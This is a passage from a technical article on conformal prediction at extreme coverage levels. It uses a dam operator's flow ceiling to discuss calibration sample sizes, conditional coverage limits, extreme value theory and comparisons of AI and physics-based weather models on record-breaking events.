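| 90% | 900th | 8.5% to 11.6% | 0.93 to 1.09 |
| 99% | 990th | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.80 to 1.36 |
| 99.9% | 999th | 0.005% to 0.30% | 0.58 to 4.4 |

Suppose the forecast falls short by more than 100 cubic metres per second on one day in 1,000. The operator's margin at 99.9% could easily be anywhere from 58 to 440. Its median is 120, but its average is 177 because a few calibration sets contain a very large error. With a lighter tail of ξ = 0.2, the corresponding range is 80 to 181. The largest score is least reliable when tails are heavy, and heavy tails are the usual reason for wanting a high confidence level.

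Pasche and colleagues also warn that the variance of the estimated quantile can be huge even when α is slightly above the floor. A calibration set that only just meets the minimum in the first table gives a finite interval, but one too unreliable for deciding the height of a dam.

### When the largest score is high enough

A more cautious operator might ask how many days it takes to be 95% sure that the largest score gives the required coverage. The largest score falls short only if all n_c scores lie below the true quantile, which happens with probability (1−α)^(n_c). The operator needs this probability to be at most 5%.

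For 95% coverage, 59 points are enough. The number rises to 299 for 99%, 2,995 for 99.9%, 29,956 for 99.99%, and 299,572 for 99.999%. These numbers are close to 3/α, about three times as many points as a finite limit requires. For a 99.99% ceiling, the daily record would have to cover 82 years instead of 27.

The statistics behind these numbers are much older than conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues relate the method to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance regions, and Hong and Nasreddine credit the same work with early prediction intervals based on ranked observations. Split conformal prediction applies Wilks's reasoning to a model's errors, whereas his intervals used no inputs or model.

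The extra assurance also raises the ceiling. With ξ = 0.5, the largest of 2,995 scores is typically about twice the true 99.9% quantile. An operator who distrusts the largest score, perhaps because it could be a faulty gauge reading, can use the second largest, but then needs about 4,740 days for the same assurance.

### A guarantee for one small calibration set

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this kind of assurance into the conformal method. The paper deals with surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow engineering simulations. Calibration sets for these models are often small because each simulation or experiment is expensive, and because an engineer may want a separate error estimate for each part of an aircraft.

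With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, they report that about 46% of conformal predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have true coverage below 86%.

Their method chooses a higher-ranked score, just as moving from the 900th score to roughly the 915th makes the dam operator 95% sure of 90% coverage. The user sets a minimum coverage and how confident they want to be of reaching it, and the beta distribution gives the lowest rank that meets both. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the rule selects the 96th of 100 scores instead of the 91st. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe essentially the same correction as running split conformal prediction at a slightly smaller α.

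Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues tested the method on simulated bell-shaped errors, repeating the calibration 10,000 times with sets of 100 and 1,000 points. The distribution of coverage shifted upwards, as expected from the theory. The correction was small with 1,000 points, and the new rule and the standard one converge as the sets grow.

With 100 points, moving from the 91st score to the 96th typically widens the interval by about 20% if the errors are bell-shaped, and by about 44% if they follow a power law with ξ = 0.5. The researchers suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence if the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

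Unlike an average guarantee, this method lets the user bound the coverage of the one predictor they have. It also works in reverse, giving a lower bound on the coverage of an existing predictor at a chosen confidence level. For example, the operator's 90% ceiling from 999 days has a true coverage of at least 88.4% with 95% confidence.

But the number of calibration scores still limits the method, which needs more data than the standard one at the same level. With 999 days, even the largest score gives only 63% confidence of reaching 99.9% coverage. The highest coverage that the operator can promise with 95% confidence is 99.7% with 999 days and 97.0% with 100 points. For any higher coverage, no calibration score meets the requirement, so the limit is infinite again. The guarantee also requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones.

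Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the method especially for calibrating many regions separately, but the 95% confidence applies to each region individually. An engineer with 20 regions should expect one to fall short of its minimum coverage. If the regions' data are independent, the chance that at least one falls short is 64%. To be 95% sure that all 20 reach 99.9% coverage, the engineer would need about 6,000 calibration points in each region, twice as many as for a single region.

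## What average coverage hides about extreme events

An operator who cannot get a finite 99.99% ceiling might settle for a 90% ceiling, for which 999 calibration days are more than enough. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the river may then exceed the ceiling on 1,000 days. The guarantee doesn't restrict which days these are, so they could include all 100 days with the highest flows, as long as the ceiling holds on 9,000 of the other 9,900.

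A flow ceiling that fails in every flood is no use to a dam operator. The operator could instead require the ceiling to hold 90% of the time in storm conditions, or on 90% of the days when the flow turns out to be extreme. These requirements differ because the operator knows the weather before setting the ceiling but learns the flow only afterwards.

### Judging a ceiling by the worst days

Suppose the weather readings carry no information about the flow, so the best possible ceiling is the same every day. A perfect 90% ceiling is then the river's true 90% quantile. The highest 10% of flows lie above that quantile by definition, so even a perfect 90% ceiling covers none of the days in the top 1%. To cover 90% of those days, a constant ceiling may miss only the top 0.1% of flows, which makes it a 99.9% ceiling.

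Informative inputs help, but often not by much. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where a third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. The "extremist" knew it too, but always forecast 2.5 more. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

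Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

Ceilings have the same problem. In that simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% ceiling holds for about 27% of the largest 5% of outcomes and about 8% of the largest 1%. A ceiling 2.5 higher holds for nearly all of them but is far too high the rest of the time. The problem shrinks as outcomes become more predictable, but even if the forecaster could predict 90% of the variance, its 90% ceiling would hold for only about 68% of the largest 1%.

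Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by the forecast avoids the problem. Tichy (2023) explains why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. It is fairer to take all the products with forecasts of about ten and check whether they sold ten on average. Likewise, the operator can take all the days with a ceiling near 300 and check whether the flow exceeded it on about one in ten of those days.

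An operator may still have good reason to want protection on the days with the highest flows, but that requires a higher confidence level. A 90% ceiling can fail on those days without being a bad 90% ceiling.

### Why no method can cover every kind of weather

Requiring 90% coverage in storm conditions is more reasonable, since a perfect 90% ceiling for each day's weather would meet it. Marginal coverage doesn't ensure this, and coverage can be lowest in rare conditions. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input and the outcome are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of the input–outcome pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. It contains 97% of outcomes when the input is zero, but none for the 3% of inputs more than 2.15 from zero.

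Ideally, the ceiling would have 90% coverage for every possible set of weather readings. Lei and Wasserman, and Vovk (2012) in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, so that exact values never repeat, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

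Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let x be tomorrow's exact weather readings, which have never occurred. Imagine a second river that behaves like the real one except on a tiny share ε of days, when the readings are exactly x and the flow is a million cubic metres per second. The guarantee has to hold for this river too, so the ceiling at x must be at least a million with probability at least 90%.

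A record of n days from the second river contains one of these strange days with probability at most nε. If ε is small enough, the two rivers almost always produce the same record, and therefore the same ceiling. So the real river's ceiling at x is also at least a million with probability at least 90%, minus an amount we can make as small as we like. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so the ceiling at x is infinite with probability at least 90%.

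This applies to every river with continuous weather readings, however smoothly its flow depends on the weather, because no finite record can rule out a spike at x. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a method with this guarantee produces intervals no shorter on average than those from a method that ignores the data, which could include every possible flow with probability 90% and none otherwise.

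An assumption about the distribution can remove the obstacle. For example, if the errors in a linear regression are normally distributed with constant variance, the standard prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input. The obstacle also disappears when input values repeat. If the only input were the month, the operator could calibrate January's ceiling on past Januaries.

### Protecting every group of days

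The operator may not need coverage for every exact set of readings, only for every group of days that is not too small. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues study this requirement as coverage of at least 1−α in every group of inputs whose probability is at least δ.

One way to guarantee coverage of at least 1−α in every group containing at least a fraction δ of the days is to raise marginal coverage to 1−αδ. For α = 10% and δ = 1%, that is 99.9%. A 99.9% ceiling fails on 0.1% of all days, so even if all of those failures fall in a single group containing 1% of the days, the ceiling fails on only 10% of that group.

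Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude-looking solution. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that protects all such groups without assumptions about the data distribution can have intervals at most 10% shorter, on average, than the shortest ones with 99.9% marginal coverage. It can achieve that saving by occasionally returning an empty interval.

Protecting rare groups therefore requires extreme quantile levels. With 999 calibration days, the operator has just enough data for a finite ceiling at δ = 1%, but at δ = 0.1% the ceiling is infinite. The protection also makes the margin much larger. In a heavy tail, going from the 90% to the 99.9% level multiplies the quantile by about 100^ξ, which is about 2.5 for ξ = 0.2 and 10 for ξ = 0.5.

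The guarantee is so demanding because it applies to so many groups. Each day has its own combination of weather readings, so any collection of days forms a group of inputs, including the days with the worst floods. Barber and colleagues prove that a method with this guarantee must also have 90% coverage given any event of probability at least 1%, even one that depends on the outcome. One such event is that the flow is in the top 1% for that day's weather. The method must therefore cover at least 90% of these extreme flows, but even a perfect 90% ceiling covers none of them because it lies below the top 10% of flows for each day's weather.

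The intervals may be shorter if the operator names the groups that matter. Barber and colleagues give a method for any chosen family of groups, which may overlap. For each day, it computes the margin needed by every sufficiently common group that contains the day, and uses the largest. The intervals are nearly as short as possible for a method of this type if the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way, is well below δn_c/(log n_c)². That limit is about 0.2 for δ = 1% and n_c = 999 days, but any family that can tell two days apart has a VC dimension of at least 1, so the result doesn't help with groups this rare unless the record is much longer.

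### Calibrating each group by itself

A simpler option, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, is to rank the scores separately within a few non-overlapping groups, as with the snowmelt season earlier. The operator has to fix the groups without looking at the calibration data.

Each group must meet the minimum sample size separately. If storms occur on 1% of days, a 90% ceiling for storm days needs at least 9 past storm days, which takes about 900 days of records. A single 99.9% ceiling for all days needs 999. Naming the group in advance therefore requires only slightly less data, but it allows the ceiling to stay low on the other 99% of days.

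If the record contains ten storms, the storm ceiling uses the largest of their ten errors. For independent storms, its true coverage is below 90% in 35% of calibration sets and below 80% in 11%. A finite 99% storm ceiling needs at least 99 storms, or about 27 years of records, and a 99.9% ceiling needs about 274 years. Vovk advises keeping a typical group at about 100 cases or more, which would also require about 27 years of storm records.

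Groups can also be defined by the outcome. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a permitted error rate of 5%, where an error means the predicted set leaves out the correct label. With pooled calibration, the average error rate over eight random splits of the data was 3.64% for genuine emails and 9.06% for spam. Calibrating on each class separately changed the rates to 5.10% and 5.15%.

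The operator could do the same by treating flows above 500 as a separate class. If ten of the 999 days belong to that class, tomorrow's interval includes a candidate flow above 500 unless its error would be larger than the errors on all ten days. The interval then contains the actual flow on at least 90% of the days when the flow exceeds 500.

If the forecast is the same every day, the resulting ceiling is the forecast plus the largest error on record, which is the same as the ordinary 99.9% ceiling. With better forecasts, a flow of 500 on a dry August day might require a larger error than in any past flood, and the interval can then leave out all flows above 500.

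### Compromises for rare groups

Storm days are likely to be both few and hard to predict. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions about the course of Alzheimer's disease, found that each of these properties caused a different method to give too little coverage. Pooled calibration did so in groups whose errors had a heavier tail than the population's. Group-wise calibration did so in small groups, because the software replaced infinite bands with finite ones. Coverage fell to about 60% in groups with a single calibration case.

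Pooling similar groups provides more data for each threshold. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a method that clusters classes with similar scores and calibrates each cluster together. The rarest classes, which have too few cases to join a cluster, get the threshold for the whole calibration set.

Another compromise is macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the coverage in each class. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) gives a method for it. A rare class counts as much as a common one, but with ten classes, a 90% average still allows full coverage in nine and none in the tenth.

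The threshold can also vary with chosen functions of the inputs, such as indicators for overlapping groups. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites an earlier bound of Kd/(n+1) on the coverage error, where d is the number of functions and n is the number of calibration cases. K is larger for smaller groups, and is 100 for a group containing 1% of cases. With five functions and 999 calibration cases, the bound allows an error of 50 percentage points in such a group.

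*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a bound that does not require choosing groups. For any δ, at least a share 1−δ of inputs have coverage of 1−α/δ or more, averaged over calibration sets. With a 90% ceiling (α = 10%), at least 80% of inputs therefore have coverage of 50% or more, but the bound guarantees nothing about the worst-covered 10%. To guarantee 90% coverage for all but 1% of inputs, the operator would again need α = 0.1%.

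Colombo also gives a bound based on the variance of coverage across inputs, which was about 0.01 in tests of several methods at a 95% target. With that variance, at least 95% of inputs have coverage above 50%, ignoring the error in estimating the variance. The bound gives no minimum coverage for 99% of inputs. Estimating the variance requires estimating coverage at each input, and there is little data for this in rare conditions. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes a similar point about checking coverage group by group, which takes a large sample from each group.

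## Predicting quantiles beyond the training data

Conformalized quantile regression adds the same correction to every upper bound, so any difference between the bounds for a dry day and a snowmelt day has to come from the quantile model. At extreme quantile levels, there is too little data both to train that model and to calibrate it. Pasche and colleagues note that both steps then typically require extrapolation.

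Suppose the developers trained the river model on 5,000 days of data, or nearly 14 years. The expected number of training days with a flow above the true 99.99% quantile is 0.5.

### Why the quantile loss fails at extreme levels

The simplest model predicts the same ceiling every day. At the 99.99% level, if the ceiling is just below the highest flow on record, raising it by one unit lowers the quantile loss by 0.9999 on the day of that flow and raises it by 0.0001 on each of the other 4,999 days, so the total loss falls by 0.5. Raising the ceiling above the highest flow only adds to the loss. The best ceiling is therefore the highest flow on record, both at 99.99% and at every other level above 99.98% (1 − 1/5,000), such as 99.999%.

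A linear model with ten inputs has a similar problem. At these levels, its fitted quantile is at or above every training flow and typically equals just eleven of them, one for each input and one for the intercept. Halving the other 4,989 flows would not change the fit.

A new day's flow can exceed this ceiling only if the ceiling, refitted with that day included, equals that flow. This equality can hold for at most eleven of the 5,001 days, and each day is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a miss is at most 11/5,001, or 0.22%. The actual chance is usually close to that limit, which is 22 times the permitted 0.01%.

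Flexible models can do worse. A neural network large enough to pass through every training flow has zero loss at every level, so minimizing the loss does not favor a higher ceiling at 99.99% than at 90%. In *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that, for linear models with many more inputs than training cases, standard training produces a ceiling that passes through all the training outcomes and covers about 50% of new ones, whatever the requested level.

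### Under-coverage at ordinary levels

Quantile regression also tends to cover too little at ordinary levels. Bai and colleagues proved this for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, where the true quantile is itself linear. With d inputs and n training cases, both large, and a small ratio d/n, the coverage at level τ is about

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n.

With ten training cases per input, a nominal 90% upper bound covers about 86% of outcomes, so the outcome exceeds it on about one day in seven instead of one in ten.

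On six real data sets, linear models trained at the 90% level covered between 89% and 90% of test outcomes. Neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units covered 88% on the bicycle-hire data, but only 63% on the data about crime in American communities, which had 1,599 training cases. When only the last layer of the same networks was trained, coverage was between 88% and 90%, which suggests that overfitting caused the low coverage.

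Errors in the fitted coefficients make the ceiling too high on some days and too low on others. Even if these errors average to zero, they raise the overall miss rate, because more outcomes lie just below the true quantile than just above it. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given flow falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 40 cubic metres per second. A 99.99% ceiling that is 40 too high has a miss rate of 0.004%, and one that is 40 too low has a miss rate of 0.027%. If each happens half the time, the average is 0.015%, about 50% above the 0.01% target. With errors of 80 in each direction, the average is nearly four times the target.

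Bai and colleagues proved that this effect lowers coverage at levels above 75% when the noise is symmetric with a single peak, under some further conditions. The loss is at least proportional to the square of the error in the coefficients. An error in the intercept moves the ceiling the same way every day, and it can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise.

You can't detect the problem from the model's errors on its own training data. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Gibbs and Candès, 2025) showed that intervals based on those errors contain the true value less often than they should when the number of input variables grows in proportion to the amount of data, and that adding data does not help if the ratio stays the same.

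### Correcting the bias without a calibration set

*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) proposed three corrections that use all the data for training. In its simulations at the 90% level, with 300 training cases and 90 inputs, uncorrected quantile regression missed more than twice as often as it should have.

The first correction is to train the model at a higher quantile level than the desired coverage. Under Bai and colleagues' formula, getting 90% coverage with ten training cases per input variable requires training at about 94.4%. Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level from the data. They leave out each training case in turn, fit the ceiling to the rest, and check how often it covers the omitted case.

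The second correction adds a constant to the predictions, chosen by the same check. Both corrections would normally require n refits for every setting tried, but Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut. Fitting a quantile regression also produces a dual variable for each training case, which measures how fast the total loss rises as that case's outcome rises. A positive value means the outcome would exceed a ceiling fitted without that case, so one fit replaces the n refits.

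The third correction works like full conformal prediction, but rejects a candidate outcome if its dual variable exceeds a fixed threshold. An earlier version drew the threshold at random, and in one simulation the average ceiling varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw.

The researchers tested the corrections on two data sets, predicting crime rates from 400 training cases and up to 99 inputs, and how often news articles were shared from 200 cases and up to 55 inputs. All three corrections kept the coverage of 90% intervals close to the target, while the coverage of uncorrected quantile regression fell as the number of inputs grew. The first two corrections gave shorter intervals than any other method with accurate coverage, including CQR, which had to set aside a quarter of the data for calibration. With the third correction, whether an outcome fell outside its interval was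 least related to the inputs, but the intervals were wider and each prediction took more computation.

These experiments used a 90% target, and the methods would be hard to use at 99.99%. In the simulations, raising the training level worked only up to d/n = 0.1. Beyond that, even a level near 100% gave too little coverage, and the researchers had to add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The count of touched training outcomes explains this limit. Outcomes exceed even the highest ceiling from a linear quantile regression about d/n of the time, so d/n cannot be much larger than the permitted miss rate. A miss rate of 0.01% therefore requires about 10,000 training days per input, or about 300 years of data for a river model with ten inputs.

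The leave-one-out check is also too coarse at this level. With 5,000 training days, it measures coverage in steps of 0.02 percentage points, twice the permitted miss rate.

### Modelling the excesses over a threshold

To predict a quantile too extreme to estimate from the data alone, developers need an assumption about the tail. The peaks-over-threshold method uses one from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. Developers choose a threshold u that is high but still has plenty of observations above it, then fit a distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which those observations exceed u.

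The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). For an outcome above the threshold, the chance that the excess is larger than z is approximately

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ has the same units as the outcome and stretches or compresses the curve. The shape ξ is the tail index. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), and for negative ξ the excess cannot be larger than σ/|ξ|.

A theorem proved by Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and by Pickands in 1975 justifies using this curve. If the distribution of the rescaled excesses converges as the threshold rises towards the upper end of the data's distribution, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit is a GPD. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem for averages and note that a large majority of well-known distributions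 satisfy its condition. The finite lists on which every rule below the floor failed do not satisfy it, because their largest value has a positive probability.

The quantile formula follows in two steps. Let τ₀ be the level of the threshold, so that an outcome exceeds u with probability 1−τ₀. The chance of exceeding u by more than z is then 1−τ₀ times the GPD expression. Setting this equal to 1−τ and solving for z gives the quantile at the higher level τ:

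Q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1−τ₀)/(1−τ))^ξ − 1].

For ξ = 0, the second term is σ times the natural logarithm of (1−τ₀)/(1−τ).

Suppose the threshold is the 95% quantile and the scale is 1. For the 99.99% quantile, the ratio in the formula is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The table shows how far three quantiles lie above the threshold.

| Tail index ξ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
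| 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 27.5 |

If the river's 95% quantile is 300 cubic metres per second and the scale is 40, the 99.99% quantile is 549 for ξ = 0 and 1,401 for ξ = 0.4. The 99% quantiles differ much less, at 364 and 390. Most of the excesses lie where the four curves are close together, so ξ remains quite uncertain.

With 5,000 independent days, about 250 flows exceed the 95% quantile. If the true ξ is 0.25, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 0.08, so estimates of 0.1 or 0.4 would not be unusual. The 99.99% quantile is then 14.9 times the scale above the 95% quantile, and its estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 times the scale. The same number of days of real river flows carries less information, because flows on neighbouring days are similar.

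### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves many excesses to fit, but the GPD may describe them poorly and bias the estimates, because the theorem applies only as the threshold rises. A high threshold reduces this bias but leaves few excesses, so the estimates vary more from one sample to another.

The normal distribution shows both effects. Its 99.99% quantile is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, and its tail index ξ is 0. The next table gives estimates of that quantile extrapolated from three thresholds, with ξ fixed at 0 and the scale estimated from 5,000 observations.

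| Threshold | Observations above it | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% quantile | 1,000 | 5.08 | 0.11 |
| 95% quantile | 250 | 4.24 | 0.15 |
| 99% quantile | 50 | 3.89 | 0.20 |

The lowest threshold gives the most stable estimate, but that estimate is far too high. Here the bias makes the ceiling higher than necessary, but for other distributions it can make the ceiling too low. Estimating ξ as well would reduce the bias but increase the standard error.

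In theory, the number of excesses should grow without limit as the sample grows, while their share of the sample shrinks to zero. This condition doesn't determine which threshold the developers should use with 5,000 days. They can try several thresholds and check whether the extrapolated quantile stays roughly stable.

### Letting the tail depend on the inputs

Extreme quantile regression lets the tail vary with the inputs, whereas a single GPD for all days would give August the same tail as the snowmelt season. The version based on excesses works as follows.

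1. The developers train an ordinary quantile model at an intermediate level, such as 95%, where the data are still plentiful.
2. They subtract the predicted 95% quantile from each training flow and keep the positive differences. These are the excesses, each measured from its own day's threshold.
3. They fit a GPD whose scale and tail index depend on the inputs, choosing the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable.
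4. For a new day, they put the predicted threshold, scale and tail index into the quantile formula.

Suppose the predicted 95% quantile is 320 with a scale of 50 on a snowmelt day, and 16 with a scale of 2 on a dry day. If ξ = 0.25 on both days, the 99.99% quantiles are 1,066 and 46.

Overfitting in the first step affects the later steps. If a flexible model fits the training flows too closely, too few flows exceed its predictions, and the excesses are too small. The developers can avoid this by measuring each day's excess over the prediction of a model trained without that day.

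Engelke and colleagues describe several ways to carry out the third step. Older methods make the GPD parameters linear functions of the inputs, or sums of smooth curves. Three newer families use machine learning:

- **Random forests.** An ordinary random forest estimates quantiles from weighted training outcomes, so it can never predict a flow above the highest on record. The extreme version uses the forest only to decide which past days resemble the new one. It then fits a GPD to the excesses, giving more weight to the similar days.
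- **Gradient boosting (GBEX).** This method starts with the same GPD for every day and adds many small decision trees, each of which adjusts the scale or the tail index to fit the excesses a little better.
- **Neural networks (EQRN).** The network takes the inputs and returns the scale and tail index. Its training loss measures how improbable the observed excesses are under those parameters.

All three have to divide a small number of excesses among many kinds of day. If a forest bases its estimate for snowmelt days on a fifth of the 250 excesses, the standard error of ξ rises from 0.08 to about 0.18. If the scale stays the same, moving ξ from one standard error below 0.25 to one above puts the 99.99% quantile about four times as far above the threshold. A common compromise is to let the scale vary freely and keep ξ constant or nearly constant, although this hides any real difference in tail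 heaviness between rain floods and snowmelt floods.

None of these models guarantees coverage. Engelke and colleagues explain that a model may have the wrong form and that its parameters contain estimation error. The upper bound therefore still needs calibration, which at extreme levels means fitting a separate GPD to the calibration scores.

The GPD also extrapolates only in the outcome. It helps when a rare flow occurs under familiar weather, but it still depends on a threshold and scale predicted from the inputs. If the weather is unlike anything in the training data, those predictions may be wrong.

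### AI weather models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is a large-scale test of how machine-learning models handle unprecedented events. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while traditional models solve physical equations for the atmosphere.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It defines a record as a value more extreme than any at the same grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

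The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe university that took part in the study, lists possible remedies: adding simulated extremes to the training data, training methods based on extreme value statistics, and hybrids with physical models.

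Later work has challenged this reading. Each of these AI models is trained to produce a single forecast that minimizes squared or absolute error, so its forecast tends toward the mean or the median of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high has a 60% chance of being 34°C and a 40% chance of being 42°C, the mean is 37.2°C and the median is 34°C, so neither would break a record of 39°C. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may well break the record.

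In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the resulting errors for 2022. The table gives their figures for heat records.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records ÷ actual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
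| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best when the researchers scored only the days when a record occurred. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because such a score leaves out false alarms. On a score that includes them, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. But that score is also biased, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

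Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and also scored the days on which a model predicted a record. HRES still did better. Predicting the middle of the possible outcomes also doesn't fully explain the AI models' larger errors. An ideal forecast drawn at random from those outcomes would, on average, fall as far short of an observed record as their mean, and its squared error would be larger. The same is true of the median if the outcomes are symmetric around it. HRES predicts too many heat records, which helps it on days when one occurs, but it predicts about the right number of cold and wind records and generally has the smallest errors on those too. Some of its advantage over these AI models may therefore be real.

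The AI models did better in a different comparison. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) first converted each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution, using the relation between forecasts and outcomes in the test data. This removes errors that a user could correct, such as forecasts that are consistently too cool. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

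The newest AI weather models produce probabilities directly by generating an ensemble of many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, the mean squared errors of the AI models' probabilities of a record were 21% and 24% lower than the physical ensemble's.

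Wessel and colleagues removed much of the gap with a simple statistical correction based on the physical ensemble's errors from 2018 and 2019. After the correction, only 9–16% of records lay above all the ensemble's forecasts, but it predicted records too often and its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the AI models.

The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of current conditions that is also the starting point for forecasts. The ranking varied with the measure and the time of day when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The AI models led again when the comparison used 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of records exceeded every one of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

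The study covers one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. A local record may also be a weaker test of extrapolation than it sounds, because the models learn from the whole globe and a temperature that is new to London may appear elsewhere in the training data. Each record in the study also had to exceed only about 1,200 earlier values for the same place, month and hour, which in a stable climate puts it at roughly the 99.9th percentile.

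Even a perfect ensemble of 64 forecasts would be too small to give a 99.99% upper bound on tomorrow's temperature. The temperature would exceed the highest forecast with probability 1/65, or about 1.5%, so a forecaster would still have to extrapolate the tail.

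## Extrapolating the calibration errors with extreme value theory

Ranking 999 calibration scores cannot give the dam operator a finite 99.99% ceiling. Extreme conformal prediction follows the steps of split conformal prediction, but estimates the required score quantile by extrapolating with a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Pasche and colleagues released the method in May 2025 and published it in the journal *Extremes* in 2026.

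### The algorithm

For an upper limit with miss probability α, the method works as follows.

1. The developers train an extreme quantile regression model, which predicts the quantile Q(x) at level 1−α for inputs x.
2. The operator scores each calibration day by y − Q(x), the measured flow minus the predicted quantile.
3. The operator takes the 95% quantile of the scores as a threshold and fits a GPD to the excesses above it. With 999 days, there are 50 excesses.
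4. The operator extrapolates the fitted curve to get a correction.
5. The operator adds the correction to tomorrow's predicted quantile.

Nearly all the scores are negative, because the flow is almost always far below its predicted 99.99% quantile. Suppose the threshold is −60, the fitted scale is 8 and ξ = 0.1. The 99.99% quantile of the scores is then −60 + 8.6 × 8, or about 9. Adding this to a predicted quantile of 1,066 on a snowmelt day gives a ceiling of 1,075.

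The first model can be a black box. If its predictions are 50 too low every day, all the scores rise by 50, the correction rises by 50, and the ceiling stays the same. Errors that differ from day to day do not cancel this way.

The same extrapolation works with other scores, such as the plain error of an ordinary forecast. Pasche and colleagues also describe a two-sided version, which uses the score from conformalized quantile regression and needs a second model for the lower extreme quantile.

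### Why the plain extrapolation falls short

The correction of 9 is an estimate. As with a quantile model, errors that average to zero still raise the miss rate.

*Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (Johnston, 2025) proves this for any unbiased quantile estimate, provided larger values are always less likely than smaller ones.

For an exponential distribution, Johnston gives an exact formula. Suppose the limit should have a probability p of exceedance, and the user estimates it from n observations by multiplying their average by ln(1/p). The estimate is unbiased, but a new observation exceeds it with probability

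(1 + ln(1/p)/n)^(−n).

With 50 observations and p = 1%, the formula gives 1.22%. The operator needs a smaller p, because scores exceed the threshold on 5% of days but should exceed the 99.99% quantile on only 0.01%, or one excess in 500. With p = 0.2% and 50 excesses, the formula gives 0.286%, so the river would exceed the ceiling 43% more often than intended, even if the operator knew that the tail was exponential.

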